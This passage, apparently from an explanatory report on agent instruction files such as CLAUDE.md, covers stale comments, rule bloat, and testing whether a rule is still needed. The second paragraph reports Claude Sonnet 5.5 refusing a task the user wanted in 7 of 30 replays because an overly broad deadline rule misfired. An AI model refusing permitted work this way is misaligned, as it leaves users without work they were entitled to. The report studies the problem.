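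Outdated text accounted for 48 of the 118 agent failures that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded in six weeks, although 35 of the 48 turned up on a single day of auditing. When asked to look for outdated statements, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the 47 known ones in a typical run. In a test with planted errors, three Claude models caught most wrong file paths but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does. An outdated comment about retries would be more like a wrong description than a wrong path.

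An overly broad rule can also block work the user wants. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository had a rule against non-essential work when a deadline was close. In the replays, the system clock made old deadlines look imminent, and Sonnet 5.5 refused the task in 7 of 30 runs.

Teams rarely delete rules once they have added them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Older instructions were less likely to be deleted, which Chakrabarti attributes to people forgetting why they were there. In this model, the chance that somebody can still recover the reason after a commits is

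e^(−0.222a)

Maintainers' memory halves about every three commits and falls to 11% after ten. This estimate comes from deletion rates, since nobody asked the maintainers directly. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason.

Chakrabarti then had models maintain sets of instructions over 51 rounds. Without comments, the sets ended up 211.3% larger than a reference set. When the models could add comments recording why they had added each instruction, the excess was 1.4%, and the instructions worked equally well. Only the model maintaining the instructions saw the comments, so the experiment supports giving reasons to help maintainers remove a rule safely, but it doesn't show that a reason stops an agent from overwriting code.

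A team can also test whether it still needs a rule by deleting it in a copy of the repository and repeating the task that once went wrong. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 such sessions in ten minutes for about $3.55. Three clean runs aren't enough to justify dropping the payment rule, because an agent that adds retries in 30% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of adding none in three runs.

Another drawback of measures that preserve code in general is that they also protect mistakes. A rule or comment about card charges doesn't have this problem, but someone has to know about the exception to write it.
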